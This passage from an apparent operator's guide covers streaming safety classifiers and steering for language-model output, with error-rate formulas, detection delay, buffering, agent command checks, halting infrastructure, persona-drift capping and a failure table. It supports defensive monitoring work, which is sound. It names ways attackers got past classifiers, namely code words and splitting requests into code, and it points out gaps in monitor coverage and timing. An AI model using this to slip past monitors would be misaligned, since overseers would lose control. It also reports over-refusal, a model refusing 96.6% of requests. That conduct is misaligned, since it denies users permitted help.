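An operator can combine families, for instance by steering the opening and checking the rest of the response for harmful content that the steering missed. The comparison should also include a classifier that stops the response. It can't make the writing worse, but when it stops a response by mistake, the user loses the rest of the answer. If two schedules perform equally well within sampling error, the one with fewer settings is easier to maintain.

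### What classifiers can detect partway through a response

Triggered schedules need a detector that works on unfinished text, and a detector trained on complete responses may not work well enough. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter detector wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read them whole, but 36.8% when it checked them repeatedly as they grew. A monitor of the same size, trained to score individual tokens, wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. On average, it detected a harmful response after reading the first 18%.

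Early detection can be misleading, however, because a classifier may be relying on the prompt instead of the response. In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, only 2.2% of unsafe responses contained any safe text before the harmful part. A classifier trained on such data can score well without reading far into the response.

To find out whether theirs did, they built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The classifier flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. In the harmful responses, its first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. But the classifier never flagged a safe response without also flagging its harmful partner, which suggests that the shared prompt, rather than any sign of the coming harm, triggered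 the early alarms.

Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy on matched pairs and averaged its weights with the original's. Across 12,347 responses from six benchmarks, the released version flagged 14.3% of safe responses and missed 19.5% of unsafe ones. Averaging improved overall accuracy but made the classifier worse at catching harm that began mid-response. In an earlier round of training, the copy alone caught 72.6% of such cases, while the averaged model caught 47.6%. An operator who mainly needs early alarms might therefore prefer a version closer to the copy.

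Reasoning text is harder to monitor. In 86.0% of 813 ordinary responses, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard raised its first alarm in the sentence that annotators had marked. In 569 responses that included a chain of thought, the alarm came within 128 tokens only about 66.8% of the time. An operator with a reasoning model should measure the delay separately for the reasoning and the answer.

Error rates also depend heavily on what users ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an Anthropic system for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction, reports false-alarm rates of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These traffic figures can't be compared directly with HaloGuard's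 benchmark results, because the benchmarks contain many borderline cases, while few real users ask about such weapons.

The newer system also reads the response together with the request. Attackers had evaded the older output classifier by making the model use code words, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Testers attacking both designs found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older one and 2 in 226,000 queries to one that read the request and response together, about half as many per query.

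### Step 5: set the thresholds

A streaming classifier flags a response if it triggers at any point, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains, so every check is another chance to interrupt a harmless response. If each check has a false-alarm rate f and the errors are independent, the share of harmless responses that n checks interrupt is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose each check has a false-alarm rate of f = 0.5%. Checking 1,000-token responses every 50 tokens, or 20 times each, interrupts 9.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.5% for a single check. To bring the total down to 0.5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.025%.

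Fewer checks mean a longer delay. Suppose the checks are s tokens apart and each detects ongoing harm with probability d. On average, harm begins halfway between two checks, so the next check comes s/2 tokens later. Each miss adds another s tokens, and the expected number of misses is (1 − d)/d. The mean delay is therefore

s/2 + s(1 − d)/d

With s = 50 and d = 80%, this is 25 + 12.5 = 37.5 tokens. In the table, the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same and only the spacing changes.

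| Tokens between checks | Checks in 1,000 tokens | Harmless responses interrupted | Mean delay in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 150 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% | 75 |
| 50 | 20 | 9.5% | 37.5 |
| 25 | 40 | 18.2% | 18.75 |

In practice, checks on the same response are correlated because they read much of the same text. This reduces false alarms, and if all 20 checks made the same mistakes, they would interrupt only 0.5% of harmless responses. But a classifier that misses harm once will probably miss it again. HaloGuard scores every token and still misses 19.5% of unsafe responses, whereas five independent checks that each detected 80% of unsafe responses would all miss only 0.03% of them. The operator should therefore measure both error rates on whole responses and use the formulas only for a first estimate.

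Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection. In the 20-check example with independent errors, it lowers the share of harmless responses interrupted from 9.5% to about 0.05% and raises the mean delay from 37.5 to 116 tokens. *From Judgment to Interference* reports that, on real text, requiring ten suspicious tokens instead of one raised the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98% but lowered the share of harmful responses detected from 99% to 91%.

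A rule that requires a long run of high scores also misses very short harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues therefore stop a response if a single token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. *PGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that can read every token but report a score only at some of them, which reduces the number of decisions without discarding text.

The operator can also send alarms to a more accurate classifier instead of stopping the response immediately. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system in which a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a second that used more. The second classifier makes a large difference when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful. A 9.5% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 950 harmless responses, while a 0.05% rate would interrupt about five. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier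 model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for the company's own models, which runs from activation probes to a model-based reviewer and then an investigative agent.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. OpenAI describes a monitor for long tasks that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. If the operator considers one harmful passage as bad as 49 unnecessary pauses, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1/50, or 2%. If the monitor instead stops the response altogether, and an unnecessary stop is ten times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the threshold rises to about 17%. These thresholds apply to actual probabilities of harm, and a classifier score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance.

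If no threshold keeps both false alarms and delay acceptable, the operator needs a better detector or a schedule that doesn't depend on a detector.

### What a delay costs

A delay matters less if the user hasn't seen the text yet. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text when showing the user even a little harmful text would be unacceptable. If checks run every 50 tokens and each independently has an 80% chance of detecting harmful text, holding back 50 tokens keeps all the harmful text off the screen 80% of the time, and holding back 100 tokens does so 96% of the time. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 100-token buffer makes the user wait two extra seconds.

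A system that holds text back can also rewrite it before the user sees it. The Qwen3Guard team combined their streaming classifier with a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts to replace unsafe text. On a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, this raised the share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited an average of 70 extra tokens. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0% and the wait was 101 tokens.

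The operator may have more time to stop a response that gives instructions. If the step that makes the instructions work comes 200 tokens after the onset, checking every 50 tokens gives four chances to stop the response first. If each check independently has an 80% chance of detecting the problem, all four fail 0.16% of the time.

An agent can act as soon as it has written a command, and buffering its output can't undo an email it has already sent. The check therefore has to run before the software executes the command. False alarms add up across commands too. If an agent runs 200 commands per task and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 63% of harmless tasks would be interrupted. If only five of those commands are irreversible, checking just those five would interrupt 2.5% of harmless tasks. A series of individually reversible commands could still cause harm, so a slower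 monitor should review the whole task.

Stopping a large system takes time as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts model output on the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. In that time, a model writing 50 tokens a second could produce 1,750 more tokens, and an agent acting every five seconds could take seven more actions.

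The 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to intervene. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window. If an alert took the full 30 minutes, halting the job would be only 2% of the total delay, so faster detection would help far more than a faster halt.

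Control Room is also designed to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. An operator needs to decide in advance what happens when a classifier crashes or responds too slowly. Letting the model continue leaves its text unchecked, while stopping it interrupts every harmless response until the classifier recovers.

### Step 6: test on held-out, long and multi-turn responses

The final test needs requests that the operator didn't use to build the detector or choose any setting. Lenin and colleagues chose their two thresholds on the same six benchmarks they used for evaluation. They then checked for overfitting by choosing the thresholds on half of each benchmark and testing on the other half. The overall score fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. But they had also used errors from those benchmarks to design new training data, so the second half was not fully independent of the classifier's training.

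The operator should test each kind of harmless text separately, because a low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for one kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measures false alarms separately for short prompts that tend to trigger a detector, for harmless text that closely resembles harmful text, and for conversations with several turns. Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. If a schedule interrupts none of 600 harmless responses, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.5%. Showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 responses without an interruption.

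Long tests should include harmful content after hundreds or thousands of harmless tokens. An earlier version of HaloGuard missed harm that followed a long stretch of filler. The current version was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, so for longer responses it scores one window at the start and one at the end. Together the windows cover roughly twice that length, which could leave a gap in the middle of a very long response. Instructions can also lose their effect over long tasks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering them, and it trained a model specifically to remember them better. If harm becomes more common as responses get longer, the operator should add later checks or repeat the intervention.

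Multi-turn conversations need separate tests, because a model can drift from its usual behaviour over several turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures drift along a direction in the activations that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. The study simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. Three models stayed close to their usual persona while helping with coding and writing, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² of 0.53–0.77) but was a poor predictor of how far it had moved since the previous response (R² of 0.10). A long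 coding conversation is therefore a poor test for drift, and one emotional message could cause more drift than ten ordinary turns.

In a separate test, the experimenters asked a model to play a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first response was from the model's usual assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39–0.52 in magnitude. The role also mattered, since the model gave more harmful responses as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant persona.

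The experimenters then limited the drift with activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls below a chosen level τ on the assistant direction v:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. If h · v is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 7, the formula changes nothing. The experimenters applied the cap at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. With the best settings, harmful responses to prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of general ability.

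The evidence for capping against gradual drift in long conversations consists of case studies, while the 60% reduction comes from prompts designed to break the model's safety training. The best cap was close to the average value for ordinary assistant responses. If ordinary values are spread evenly around that average, the cap adjusts about half of them, usually by a small amount, so the operator should also check the quality of harmless conversations. Capping is worth testing if harm increases as the model moves away from its usual persona, but if harm appears while the model remains close to that persona, the operator needs a detector for harmful content.

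### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the test results | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal followed by compliance | Many more responses open with a refusal than stay safe to the end | Keep checking after the refusal, or steer for longer |
| Degeneration | Repetition, broken sentences, or more responses that reach the length limit | Reduce the strength or steer fewer tokens |
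| Late relapse | Harm becomes more common with distance from the last intervention | Add later checks, or intervene again in each turn |
| Over-refusal | The model refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words or specialist terms | Raise the threshold, or add a second classifier |
| Trigger that fires after the fork | Most alarms follow the jump in the outcome curve, and steering after them changes little | Rewind past the fork, lower the threshold, or act on the opening |
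| Trigger that reads only the prompt | Alarms come in the first few tokens for both safe and harmful answers to one prompt | Retrain the detector on matched pairs |

A response can fail in some of these ways and still be scored as safe. A judge may label a degenerate response safe because it contains no usable instructions, so the operator should count these responses separately. A model can also get a high safety score by refusing almost everything. When the Qwen3Guard team trained a model only to be safe, it scored 99.7% on safety and refused 96.6% of requests. A version also rewarded for helpfulness refused 5.3% and scored 86.5% on safety with the same judge and 98.1% with a second one.

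A late relapse may also come from the model's resistance to steering rather than from a schedule that ended too soon. Extending the steering in a few test responses can distinguish the two causes. If the model returns to the harmful request while steering is still active, a longer schedule of the same kind is unlikely to help.

Correcting over-refusal can make a classifier miss more harmful responses. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline training responses as safe without adding harmful responses to match. This halved the classifier's false-alarm rate but also reduced the share of harmful responses it caught by 17 percentage points. An operator who retrains a classifier to reduce false alarms should therefore measure again how much harm it misses.

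### Step 7: recheck after each model update

A change to the model's weights, system prompt, chat template or sampling settings can move the forks or shift the detector's scores, so an old threshold may no longer have the same error rates. *PGuard* uses separate thresholds for each trained version of its classifier, for prompts and responses, and for inputs with and without images.

The quickest recheck is to run the schedule on a fixed set of harmless and harmful requests. If the error rates have changed, the operator should sample a few dozen new outcome curves. If the forks are in the same places, adjusting the thresholds may be enough. If they have moved, the operator needs to repeat the sweep and may have to choose another schedule family. The operator also needs to retest any steering vector from the old model, because the same direction may have a different effect after further training.

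Attackers can change their methods even when the model stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues found several attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers, such as splitting a harmful request into pieces of computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. Lenin and colleagues attack their prompt and response classifiers together every week, and record which of the two should have stopped each successful attack. If it was the response classifier, they can add similar examples to its training data without retraining the prompt classifier.
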